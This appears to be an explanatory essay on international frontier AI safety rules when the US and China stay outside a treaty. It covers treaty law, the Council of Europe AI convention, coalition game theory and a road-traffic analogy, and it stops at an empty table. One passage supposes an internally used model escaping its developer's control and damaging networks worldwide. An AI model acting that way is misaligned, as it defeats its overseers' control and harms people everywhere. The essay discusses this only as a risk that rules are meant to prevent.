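# Can international AI safety rules work when leading developer states stay outside the treaty?

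## Which states are outside the AI rules, and what being outside means

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Most frontier AI development happens in two countries, the United States and, some way behind it, China. International safety rules for these models can be a treaty that binds the states that join it, a standard that nobody is legally required to follow, or an agreement between just two governments.

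As of early December 2026, no treaty on the safety of frontier AI binds the United States or China. The closest is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which is not yet in force. The United States signed it in 2024 but has not ratified it. China has not signed it and cannot do so under its terms. The European Union's AI Act is binding law for its own market. The United Nations has a forum and a scientific panel, neither of which makes rules, and China is setting up an organisation for AI cooperation that has no Western members.

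Anyone designing a common safety rule therefore has to start with the two most important states outside it. Other fields have managed with such gaps. For example, the major powers belong to different treaties on road vehicles, or to none, but cars and drivers still cross borders. Whether this could work for AI depends first on how much of the field is outside the rules and what obligations a state has under a treaty it has not joined.

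### Where companies build frontier models

According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026), the United States held 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025, China held 15%, and the rest of the world held 10%. AI supercomputers here are large clusters of specialised chips on which companies train and run their models. These are the most widely quoted figures, and they come from a panel of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025.

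Measured by those shares, a treaty would lose far more coverage from the United States' absence than from China's. If every state except those two joined, the treaty would cover about a tenth of that computing power. It would cover a quarter if China joined as well, or 85% if the United States joined instead.

This measure is rough because the panel could count only the clusters it knew about, and a cluster's location does not show who controls it, since a US company can rent or build abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 such machines, ranks the two countries in the same order. It also finds that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, so the shares go out of date quickly.

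Model counts are skewed the same way, but less so. According to the panel's report, US institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and everyone else 13. These counts give a modest model the same weight as a huge one, so computing power is probably the better guide to who can work at the frontier. The report also puts the private sector's share of 2025's notable models at 91%. That matters just as much for the design of a rule, because a treaty that applied only to governments' own use of AI would miss most of what it was meant to cover.

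### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Negotiators first settle a text, and a conference or an international body adopts it. The states entitled to sign it then do so. If a treaty requires ratification, as most major ones do, signing does not yet commit a state to the rules. But Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out most of treaty law, requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the object and purpose of the treaty it signed, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. This duty is limited, and a government can end it with a letter, as the United States did in 2002 with the statute of the International Criminal Court.

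A state consents to be bound by a treaty when it ratifies it. To ratify, the state completes whatever process its own constitution requires (in the United States, the president needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate for a treaty in the constitutional sense) and then deposits a document of consent with the depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's records. A state that did not sign the treaty can accede to it instead, which has the same legal effect in a single step. Most treaties with many members enter into force only after a minimum number of states have ratified, and until then even those states have no duty to carry out the rules. Once the treaty is in force, a state that has ratified or acceded is a party to it.

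For all other states, Article 34 of the Vienna Convention provides that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without its consent. Article 35 adds that the state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. A treaty rule can bind outside states without this consent only if it becomes customary law, which happens when states generally follow the rule and regard it as law. The United States, for example, signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 and never ratified it, but treats much of it as customary law. States have no comparable settled practice on frontier AI, so for now an AI treaty can bind outside states only if they consent.

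Article 34 protects states, but not their companies abroad. A treaty reaches a company only through the law of some state, which need not be the company's home state. Any government can regulate what foreign firms sell on its territory, whether or not their home states have joined the treaty.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law was the first binding international instrument on AI, as Wahl notes in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. According to Irish Tech News, the 46 members negotiated it with the EU and 11 other states: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, Uruguay and the United States. The Council's Committee of Ministers adopted the text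 on 17 May 2024. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September, and the United States signed that day.

China did not help negotiate the convention, so it cannot sign it. Under Article 30 (Council of Europe, 2024), only the Council's member states, the EU and the non-members that took part in drafting may sign. Any other state must wait until the convention is in force and then be invited to accede, which requires the unanimous consent of the existing parties. The United States, the other leading developer state, could ratify whenever its government chose to, but China could not join this year even if it wanted to, and after that a single party could keep it out.

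Article 3 requires a party to apply the convention to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, a party can either apply the convention's principles to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may amend the declaration at any time. The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) reproduces three such declarations. Norway will apply the principles to private actors, and Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will use the AI Act to apply the principles to companies that market or use AI systems in the Union.

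The convention has wide exemptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exemption may matter most for frontier AI, because much of the safety concern is about what happens inside a company before release.

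The convention contains few requirements on safety itself. Under Article 12, parties must take measures, "as appropriate", to promote the reliability of AI systems. Article 16, the strongest provision, requires parties to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks, with documentation and monitoring, and with testing "where appropriate" before first use and after significant changes. Each party must also assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. But the standard throughout is harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The text sets no capability threshold above which a model needs special care, requires no test for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and does not cover a developer losing control of a system. Parties report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful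 means. A party can leave with three months' notice or slightly more.

The treaty is a framework, and its preamble allows for supplementary instruments, so a protocol on frontier models could one day be added. As it stands, US ratification would change little for frontier safety. The US government could choose its own measures for private companies, and the exemptions for security, defence and unreleased research would exclude much of the rest. A federal state may also reserve the right to limit its obligations to fit the division of powers between its central government and its constituent states, provided the central government itself complies.

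#### Is it in force?

The Council of Europe's AI convention is not in force, although some web pages give the opposite impression. An August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) announced that enough states had ratified the convention, including the United Kingdom, France and Norway, and that it would enter into force on 1 November 2025. But the United Kingdom and Norway have signed without ratifying, and France does not appear among the signatories.

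The records of the treaty's depositary, the Council of Europe, show two ratifications. Its *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) lists the first, by the EU, on 15 May 2026. The Dutch database still showed only that one in October. Bosnia and Herzegovina then ratified on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's list for that month, and the November list records no further change.

For the convention to enter into force, five signatories must ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. The convention therefore needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from member states. It would then enter into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. Even if all three ratifications arrived before the end of December 2026, the earliest possible date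 would be 1 April 2027.

The convention has 21 signatories: the EU, fifteen Council of Europe members (Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom) and five other states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). France, Germany and the other EU countries are absent for a legal reason. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the EU's governments concluded that the subject falls within the Union's exclusive competence, so only the Union should become a party. With 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 member states not ratifying separately, the remaining ratifications must come from a fairly small group. Under the same decision, if the EU cannot get 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, the Commission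 should propose that the member states join alongside the Union. But the parties will settle voting only after the convention enters into force, so this fallback cannot help bring it into force.

### What the major powers want instead

The leaders of both developer states spoke about AI at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Donald Trump conceded that the technology has "some bad elements" that need careful managing. According to pool reports quoted in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he then told the other leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that Xi wanted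 the United States and China to address AI's security risks together.

Neither speech changed anyone's obligations. APEC works by consensus and voluntary commitment, and as IANS points out, a leader's remarks there are not an agreement among the members. The pool excerpts identified no new order, bill or rule behind Trump's remarks. They are still good evidence about the prospects of a treaty, because a president who rejects robust regulation in any form is unlikely to send a treaty to the Senate. A narrow arrangement between the two governments, such as a dialogue or a channel for reporting incidents, is more compatible with what he said because neither side would have to call it regulation.

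US policy at home fits the speech, although the administration objects more to standing rules than to intervening. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, officials use a classified procedure to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to let the federal government use such a model for up to 30 days before they release it. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. But they also mention that the government put a hold on the release of Fable 5, a model from the US developer Anthropic. The hold led many signatories of Pax Silica, a non-binding US-led initiative on technology supply chains, to seek reassurance that they would keep their access to American models.

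China has put its diplomatic effort into a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, Xi promoted it at that year's APEC summit, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where it will tentatively have its headquarters. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for deeper cooperation on innovation, which is not the same as a safety regime. At a closed dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarise, speakers observed that the signatories included no Western countries and few African ones, and thought the initiative was more about optics than clear commitments. The speakers were anonymous policy specialists commenting within days of the signing, so their remarks are only an early impression.

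Beijing has some interest in safety. Participants in the same dialogue noted that Chinese AI law already uses the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk found in the international safety reports. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers will take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of human-level AI.

The UN is the only forum where both powers meet with every other state. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with all 193 member states. A second session, the last under the Dialogue's current mandate, will follow in New York in May 2027. The United States took part at working level, through an adviser from the White House science office who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. The Dialogue has no power to make rules. The scientific panel is designed to stay out of policy, and its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio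 and Maria Ressa, declined to make recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

The consultations for Geneva, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, also showed a division that has little to do with Washington or Beijing. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the computing power, skills and institutions to use or regulate AI. The panel's report helps explain why, citing a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. These states are outside too, but because they lack the means to take part, and a treaty text alone would not bring them in.

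The EU's AI Act applies directly in all member states and governs the marketing and use of AI systems there. It places the heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk and on the most capable general-purpose models. A 2026 amendment deferred the high-risk duties by 16 months, but the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August.

### What one developer owes

Suppose a company in California trains a new frontier model and sells access to it around the world. While it trains and tests the model in-house, it has no duties under an AI treaty. The United States has signed the Council of Europe convention, but signing creates no such duties, and even ratification would not cover most unreleased research. Federal policy invites the company to share the model with the government before release, but the company may decline. It does have duties under California's SB 53, which includes provisions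 on reporting incidents, but that is state law, and no other country can hold the United States to it.

Once the company offers the model in Paris, the AI Act applies to it, because the Act covers models offered in the EU wherever the company has its head office. A customer in a country with no AI law gets whatever precautions the company took for other reasons, and that customer's government may not be able to check them. The UN panel observes that developers largely design their own safety evaluations and that government experts mainly see the test data developers choose to share. Without independent assessment, the panel says, assurance of safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

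## Deciding whether a rule needs the absent states

Some rules fail without the United States and China, while others work almost as well without them. Before drafting a rule, a designer can ask whether an absent state would gain by breaking it if every other state followed it. If not, the absent state already has its own reasons to comply, and its signature adds little. If it would gain, the rule needs either that state's membership or some way to make breaking it less attractive. The designer then has to ask whether a breach in an absent state could harm anyone in the states that joined.

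### Coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas

Two neighbouring countries, A and B, are choosing which side of the road to drive on. The first number in each cell of the table is A's payoff and the second is B's. The sizes of the payoffs are arbitrary.

| | B drives on the left | B drives on the right |
|---|---|---|
| **A drives on the left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A drives on the right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

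If both countries drive on the right and A switches to the left, A's payoff falls from 1 to 0. The same happens if both drive on the left and A switches to the right. Neither country gains by switching, so the agreement needs no inspectors or penalties. A treaty only has to settle which of the two good outcomes the countries will pick. Economists call this a coordination problem. A third country that never signed can also follow the rule, and probably will if enough traffic crosses its border.

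Slowing a race is different. Suppose two states are racing to develop frontier AI. A state that holds back gives up an advantage worth 3, and its restraint gives each state a safety benefit worth 2.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets −1 by holding back and 0 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 0 each when they could have had 1 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and writing down a rule doesn't change any of these numbers.

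Many rules for frontier AI involve both a coordination problem and a dilemma. For example, a duty to test models before release requires a common test method, which is mostly a coordination problem. It also requires holding back a model that fails, which is a dilemma for any state whose rival is close behind. Separating the two parts in the draft would let states agree on the method without waiting for anyone else.

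There is some evidence that states already coordinate in this way. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes, compares how countries define the models that need extra scrutiny. South Korea's AI law, a framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee and a draft bill in the US Congress all use a threshold at or near 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model), though no treaty required it. But a state gives up very little by adopting a shared definition of a dangerous model, and the definition does not reduce what it would give up if it stopped building such models.

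### How many states a treaty can hold

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) studied treaties that no third party can enforce, and which therefore depend on their members' self-interest. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) defines a treaty as self-enforcing if its members do not want to change their obligations, outsiders do not want to change their behaviour, and no state wants to change its decision about joining.

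The simplest version of the model appears in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012). There are *n* identical states. A state that restrains itself loses *c* and gives every state, itself included, a benefit *b*. Since *b* is smaller than *c*, no state restrains itself alone. But *n* times *b* is larger than *c*, so all of them would be better off if every state restrained itself. States first decide whether to join the treaty. The members then decide together whether to restrain themselves, and each outsider decides for itself.

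It is easiest to work backwards. An outsider that restrained itself would lose *c* and gain only *b*, so outsiders never restrain themselves. When one member of a coalition of *k* restrains itself, it loses *c* and the members together gain *k* × *b*. The coalition therefore acts only if *k* × *b* is at least *c*, so *k* must be at least *c*/*b*. Members of a smaller coalition have a treaty but do not restrain themselves under it.

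Suppose the coalition has more members than it needs. If one leaves, the others still find restraint worthwhile and carry on. The state that left saves *c* and loses only *b*, so it is better off. This changes once the coalition is so small that one more departure would take it below *c*/*b*. A member that left then would end everyone's restraint and get nothing, so it stays. The stable coalition size is therefore the smallest whole number at or above *c*/*b*. Kolstad (2014) explains in *International Environmental Agreements among Heterogeneous Countries with Social Preferences* that the coalition holds together because a single defection would bring it down.

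In an example with ten states, each state that restrains itself gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1 but loses 3.5. Four states join the treaty. Each member receives 4 and loses 3.5, for a net gain of 0.5, while each of the six outsiders gains 4. If all ten restrained themselves, each would gain 6.5, but the treaty cannot achieve this because a fifth state's gain would fall from 4 to 1.5 if it joined.

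The table keeps *n* at 10 and *b* at 1 and varies the cost.

| Cost of restraint | States that join | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Total gain | Total if all ten restrained themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 7 | 24.5 | 35 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | – | 5 | 5 |

All ten states join the treaty only when they have almost nothing to gain from cooperating. When cooperation would be worth most, only two sign, and the other eight benefit without signing. A long list of signatories is therefore poor evidence that a treaty achieves much.

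In the model, a treaty between two states is also sturdier than the race table suggests. The table's cost of 3 and benefit of 2 give a *c*/*b* of 1.5, so the stable coalition is two, which includes both states. Each state knows that leaving would end the other's restraint. But this works only if each can see what the other is doing, which is hard for frontier AI.

The model is more useful for identifying which states have a reason to stay out than for forecasting how many will join. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of related work on environmental treaties. The early models typically produced coalitions of two or three states, and a common version of the theory never gets beyond four. But Karp and Simon show that these small numbers depend on assuming that the cost of each further step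 of restraint rises at a rate that never slows. Without that assumption, a stable coalition can be any size. Kolstad also notes that people in laboratory experiments contribute more to a common good than the theory predicts, although governments may not behave the same way.

Grabisch and colleagues find that charging states for leaving can make the stable coalition larger. In the ten-state example, a state gains 2.5 by leaving the coalition of ten, so an exit charge of 2.5 would be enough to keep all ten in. But the charge doesn't apply to states that never joined, which are the ones that matter here.

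### When states differ in size

States differ enormously in frontier AI capacity. The United States alone held three quarters of the computing power of the largest known AI supercomputers in 2025. In Kolstad's version of the model, a country's size does not affect the incentive to form a coalition but does affect how much the coalition achieves, so a few large countries achieve more than the same number of small ones. For AI, this means measuring a treaty's coverage by the computing power or frontier developers it includes, rather than by the number of member states.

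States can also gain different amounts from restraint. In a variation of the ten-state example, each act of restraint is worth 3 to one large state, L, and still worth 1 to each of the others. L will not act alone, because it would give up 3.5 to gain 3. But L and one small state, S, together gain 4 from each act, so restraint is worthwhile for the pair. If both restrain themselves, L receives 6 and gives up 3.5, for a net gain of 2.5, while S receives 2 and gives up 3.5, for a net loss of 1.5. S will refuse unless L compensates it. If L pays S 2, each comes out 0.5 ahead.

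Such payments matter a lot in the theory. *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation* (Finus and McGinty, 2015) uses a model in which costs rise with effort and identical states form a coalition of three. If states differed only in their costs, or only in their benefits, the coalition usually shrank, because some members would have done better by leaving. With well-designed payments, a coalition of every state could hold if benefits were very unequal. The paper also found a case that needed no payments, with ten states, two of which received 84% of the benefits and could act at much lower cost than the rest. That distribution is very specific. The leading developer states may well have the most to gain from safer frontier AI, but they also have the most to give up, so their costs of restraint are not low.

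Most other states give up nothing by accepting restraint, because they have no frontier development to limit. Pavlova and de Zeeuw found a similar pattern in environmental treaties. Large coalitions of unequal states were possible without payments, but only if they included countries that contributed little to the common good. An AI treaty with a hundred members, none of them frontier developers, would be an extreme example.

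### How the harm crosses a border

In the environmental models, a breach anywhere affects every state, though some may suffer more than others. With AI, whether a breach affects other states at all depends on how the harm spreads. A foreign car has to enter a country before it can hurt anyone there, so the country has a chance to check it first. But an AI model can do damage in a country where nobody has sold it or tried to sell it.

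Car safety rules are a good guide when the harm comes from a faulty product sold in the coalition's own market. Suppose a US company sells a medical assistant there that gives dangerous advice. The coalition can demand tests, fine the seller or ban the product without any absent state's agreement. If the seller stays out of the market in response, the coalition's customers lose the product but aren't exposed to its dangerous advice.

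Misuse from abroad is harder to control. A criminal group in a non-party state might use a model to break into a hospital's computers in a member state. If the developer also sells its model in the coalition's market, the coalition can require safeguards for users everywhere as a condition of sale. It has no such leverage over a developer that does not sell there, and it cannot recall a model whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can download. In these cases, the coalition needs help from the state where the developer or the attacker is based. That state may be willing to help if it fears the same criminals, which makes this partly a coordination problem, but it will be much less willing if the attackers work for it.

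An accident can also involve a model that only its developer uses. Companies use new models for their own programming and research before release, and may never release some of them. If such a model got out of its developer's control and damaged computer networks around the world, a coalition would have had no sale to forbid or product to inspect beforehand. The coalition could require companies that sell in its market to follow safety procedures in their laboratories too, but checking would require access to premises and systems in another country. In practice, a rule on internal use needs the cooperation of the developer's home state or the state that hosts its computers.

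A rule meant to slow a race between states has to include the states that are racing. If the United States and China each speed up because they fear the other will get ahead, promises of restraint from thirty other governments do not remove that fear.

#### Why one careless developer matters

Accidents at AI developers raise what economists call a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends heavily on the least careful developer. A rule that covers only some developers can therefore have limited effect. Suppose, hypothetically, that three frontier developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophic accident over some period. The chance that none of them has an accident is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the chance of at least one is 27.1%.

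If a coalition persuades one developer to halve its risk to 5%, the overall chance falls to 23.05%. The rule has fully succeeded at the company it covers, but about 85% of the original danger remains. Even if that developer's risk fell to zero, the overall chance would still be 19% because of the other two. If all three halved their risks, it would be about 14.3%.

A reduction from 27.1% to 23.05% would still be worth having if the stakes were this high. The partial rule fails outright only if it makes another developer more dangerous. Suppose the covered developer slows down to be careful, and one rival takes advantage by cutting its own testing, raising its risk from 10% to 15%. The overall chance is then 27.3%, slightly higher than with no rule.

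#### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a restricted activity moves to places where the rule does not apply. A company may move its training runs to a data centre in a non-party state, or customers and investors may shift to an unrestricted foreign rival. In both cases the treaty's members bear the full burden of restraint but get only part of the benefit.

This also makes a coalition harder to form. In the earlier example of ten states with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 3.5, if 40% of what each member gives up reappears outside, each act of restraint is worth only 0.6 to each state. The smallest coalition whose members gain from restraint then rises from four states to six, and each member gains only 0.1.

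There is no good measurement of leakage from an AI safety rule, partly because there have been so few such rules. The closest figure is an estimate of how soon other developers would catch up during a pause. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These are rough judgements from late 2025, and they concern catching up with today's frontier, not reaching a dangerous system. They do suggest that a US pause would last several times longer if China joined it.

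### Starting with both powers, or with neither

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. They propose a halt led by the United States and China. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, check what the owners use them for, and ban some research. The United States and China would initially make up the executive council. Other states would join because of the two powers' influence, in return for benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, or under sanctions.

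The limit is a hundred times lower than the 10²⁶ threshold that several countries use to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny, and it is below the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Agreement on scrutiny therefore does not show that governments are close to agreeing on a halt. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist, that verification could expose sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead.

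The proposal includes the right states by the test at the start of this section, because a halt is meant to stop a race and this one would cover both racers. It would also be easier to sustain than cooperation in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma if both governments shared MIRI's view of the danger. A state that believed winning the race would destroy it along with everyone else would have nothing to gain by racing while its rival held back. Each would want to stop as long as the other did, which would turn the dilemma into a coordination problem.

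Barrett's later work examines this possibility for climate change. He starts from an experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which six players had €40 each and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept what they had left. If it fell short, each had a 90% chance of losing everything. If everyone paid €2 a round, each player was certain to keep €20, compared with an expected €4 if nobody paid. Half of the ten groups still failed, and Barrett thinks the main reason is that the players could not talk to each other, which a treaty would solve. In his model, however, coordination usually collapses and the prisoner's dilemma returns if countries do not know where the catastrophic threshold lies.

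That is a serious problem for a halt on AI. Scher and colleagues set their limits low because, they say, nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities. A government that doubts the danger, or thinks it is still several steps away, will see something to gain from taking one more step. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes the current competition as one in which superintelligence could give the winner an unmatched national advantage and the threat is losing the race.

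In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht doubts that any preventive treaty will happen. He argues that without the United States "most international agreements would be a farce", because most frontier models are built there and it controls much of the supply of computing power. But the United States has little reason to join. It can regulate its own companies through domestic law, and most of what it wants from other countries has nothing to do with AI rules. Verification would expose secrets that both powers guard closely. Governments also keep changing their minds about what AI is for. The EU's AI Act began as technical market regulation and nearly failed when AI became politically important halfway through.

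Leicht is right about races and about accidents inside US developers, but "farce" is too strong a word for rules on products. The EU can enforce rules on what companies sell there without US consent, although US pressure may weaken its resolve. His point about domestic law is incomplete. Congress could slow down every US developer and still have no control over China, so the United States needs something from at least one other country. The secrecy problem seems to me the stronger part of his case, because it would remain even if both governments wanted a deal.

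Leicht expects narrow agreements after a shock, as in 1922, when the major naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty after Britain could no longer afford the arms race. Chatham House also thinks durable rules may come only after a crisis, but its view is not entirely independent because it draws on some of Leicht's work. A later development fits his prediction. In May 2026, according to GCSP's piece, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. The protocol would cover one narrow harm that neither government wants, and would not require either to slow down.

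The remaining option is for middle powers to begin without either country. These are countries with some wealth and influence but few or no frontier developers. Britain tried something like this with its AI safety summits. According to Leicht, the effort failed as more participants began to care about AI and stopped following Britain's focus on safety, which France then dropped. He thinks middle powers have no leverage over the two leaders and know less about the technology, and that the leaders may see any proposal from them as an attempt to catch up. Chatham House adds that many of these governments worry about losing access to frontier models, which makes them reluctant to support strict rules.

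A coalition could offer members something that outsiders do not get. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests allowing only states with a certified system of frontier regulation to import advanced chips. In the ten-state example, a state that joins a working coalition gives up 2.5, so access to chips would have to be worth at least that much to it. But Belfield's plan builds on US export controls, so middle powers cannot run it without the United States. It also gives the United States no reason to accept limits. Trade measures can change the payoffs in other ways, and middle powers have more of these measures available.

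How much middle powers can do without the leading developer states depends on the kind of harm. They can set safety rules for AI products sold to their own citizens, and they have more leverage together because a developer would risk losing a larger market. They can also agree on definitions, test methods and reporting formats, which the leading developer states might later adopt for convenience. But they cannot stop an AI race, and they have little control over what happens inside a laboratory in California or Hangzhou.

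Middle powers could still draft the harder rules and make them conditional. Grabisch and colleagues list a ratification threshold as one remedy for small coalitions. For AI, the threshold could name states instead of counting them, so that limits on training would begin only when both the United States and China had joined. Until then, middle powers would give up nothing, and neither leading state would have to restrain itself while the other raced. The risk is that the limits never take effect. Still, Leicht agrees with Scher and colleagues that texts should be ready before leaders suddenly need them, though they agree on little else, and middle powers could write one without anyone's permission.

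## How drivers cross borders under split road traffic treaties

Drivers regularly travel between countries that share no road traffic treaty. The United States has joined the 1949 convention on road traffic but not its 1968 successor. Germany has joined the 1968 convention but not the 1949 one, and mainland China applies neither. Yet an American can rent a car in Munich, a German can rent one in Texas, and both can get permission to drive in Shanghai. Domestic law makes most of this possible. The treaties mainly supply a common document format and a guarantee for drivers whose countries have joined the same convention. The treaties work much less well when the rules have to change.

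### The three conventions

The International Convention relative to Motor Traffic, concluded in Paris in 1926, set conditions for vehicles and drivers travelling abroad. It also created an international driving permit, a booklet that repeats the details of a driver's home licence in a standard layout and several languages. The driver still has to carry the home licence. A 1926 permit lasts one year, and few countries still rely on it (Somalia is the usual example). The convention is less important than its number of parties suggests, because most of them have since joined a later convention that replaces the 1926 one between countries that have joined both.

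The 1949 Geneva convention covers rules of the road, vehicle registration, the technical condition of visiting vehicles and driving permits. Under Article 24, a party must let visitors drive without another test if they are at least 18 and hold a valid licence from another party. It may ask them to carry an international permit, which again lasts one year. A driver who stays in the country continuously for more than a year loses this protection.

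The 1968 Vienna convention goes further into domestic law. *Overview of UN road safety legal instruments* (Huang, 2018) explains that each party must make its own road rules "conform in substance" to the convention's chapter on driving, which covers matters such as overtaking, speed and care for pedestrians. The convention also requires drivers to pass tests before they get a licence. Its international permit can last up to three years, but no longer than the home licence on which it is based.

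The 1949 convention had 103 parties in August 2026, according to the depositary's record, the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Convention on Road Traffic* (1949). The 1968 convention had 91 in April, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968). Comparing the two lists shows that 54 states are in both conventions, 49 only in the 1949 one and 37 only in the 1968 one, for a total of 140 states.

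Under Article 48, the 1968 convention replaces the earlier ones between any two states that have joined it. France therefore applies the 1968 convention with Italy and the 1949 convention with Japan, while Germany and Japan have neither convention in common.

| State | 1949 convention | 1968 convention |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Party since 1950 | Not a party |
| Mainland China | Not applied | Not a party |
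| Hong Kong and Macau | Applied by China | Not applied |
| Germany | Not a party | Party since 1978 |
| Switzerland | Signed, never ratified | Party since 1991 |
| Japan | Party since 1964 | Not a party |
| Spain | Party since 1958 | Signed, never ratified |
| France | Party since 1950 | Party since 1971 |
| Russia | Party since 1959 | Party since 1974 |
| United Kingdom | Party since 1957 | Party since 2018 |

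The years are when each state ratified or acceded, and the treaty itself sometimes took effect later. Unusually, China applies the 1949 convention in Hong Kong and Macau but has never extended it to the mainland. Britain extended the convention to Hong Kong in 1961, and Portugal did the same for Macau in 1999. When China took over each territory, it told the UN that the convention would continue to apply there.

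Even a shared treaty doesn't guarantee that one member will accept another's driving licence. Brazil and the United Kingdom have both joined the 1968 convention, but Brazil reserved the right to require a road test before drivers from countries that drive on the left can use their licences there. On paper, a British driver therefore faces stricter rules in Brazil than a German driver faces in California, where no shared treaty applies.

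### An American, a German and a Chinese driver

No two of the United States, Germany and mainland China share the 1949 or the 1968 road traffic convention, so each decides for itself what to accept from the other two countries' drivers.

Under Section 29 of its driving licence ordinance, Germany lets visitors drive on a foreign licence whatever treaties their home country has joined. It also accepts international permits issued under any of the three conventions, including the 1949 one that Germany never joined. An American can therefore carry a state licence with either a German translation or an American international permit. A mainland Chinese driver needs the translation, because China does not issue international permits. If either moves to Germany, the foreign licence is normally valid for six months, after which they need a German one.

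In the United States, each state sets its own rules for foreign drivers. California lets adult visitors drive on a valid foreign licence without an international permit. A German visitor's 1968 permit has no treaty force there, but it provides an English version of the licence, which a rental company may want to see. Visitors from mainland China can also drive on their home licences, preferably with an English translation. Visitors who become California residents have ten days to apply for a local licence. Other states have different deadlines and document rules, and a state that required an international permit would exclude mainland Chinese drivers, who cannot get one at home.

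China is stricter and does not accept any international permit, so Americans and Germans have to obtain a Chinese document. A short-term visitor can ask the traffic police for a temporary permit, which requires the home licence, a Chinese translation and some instruction in Chinese traffic law. The permit lasts as long as the visit, up to three months. Someone staying longer needs a Chinese licence, which for an ordinary car usually requires a written test but not a road test.

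| Driver from | In the United States | In Germany | In mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|
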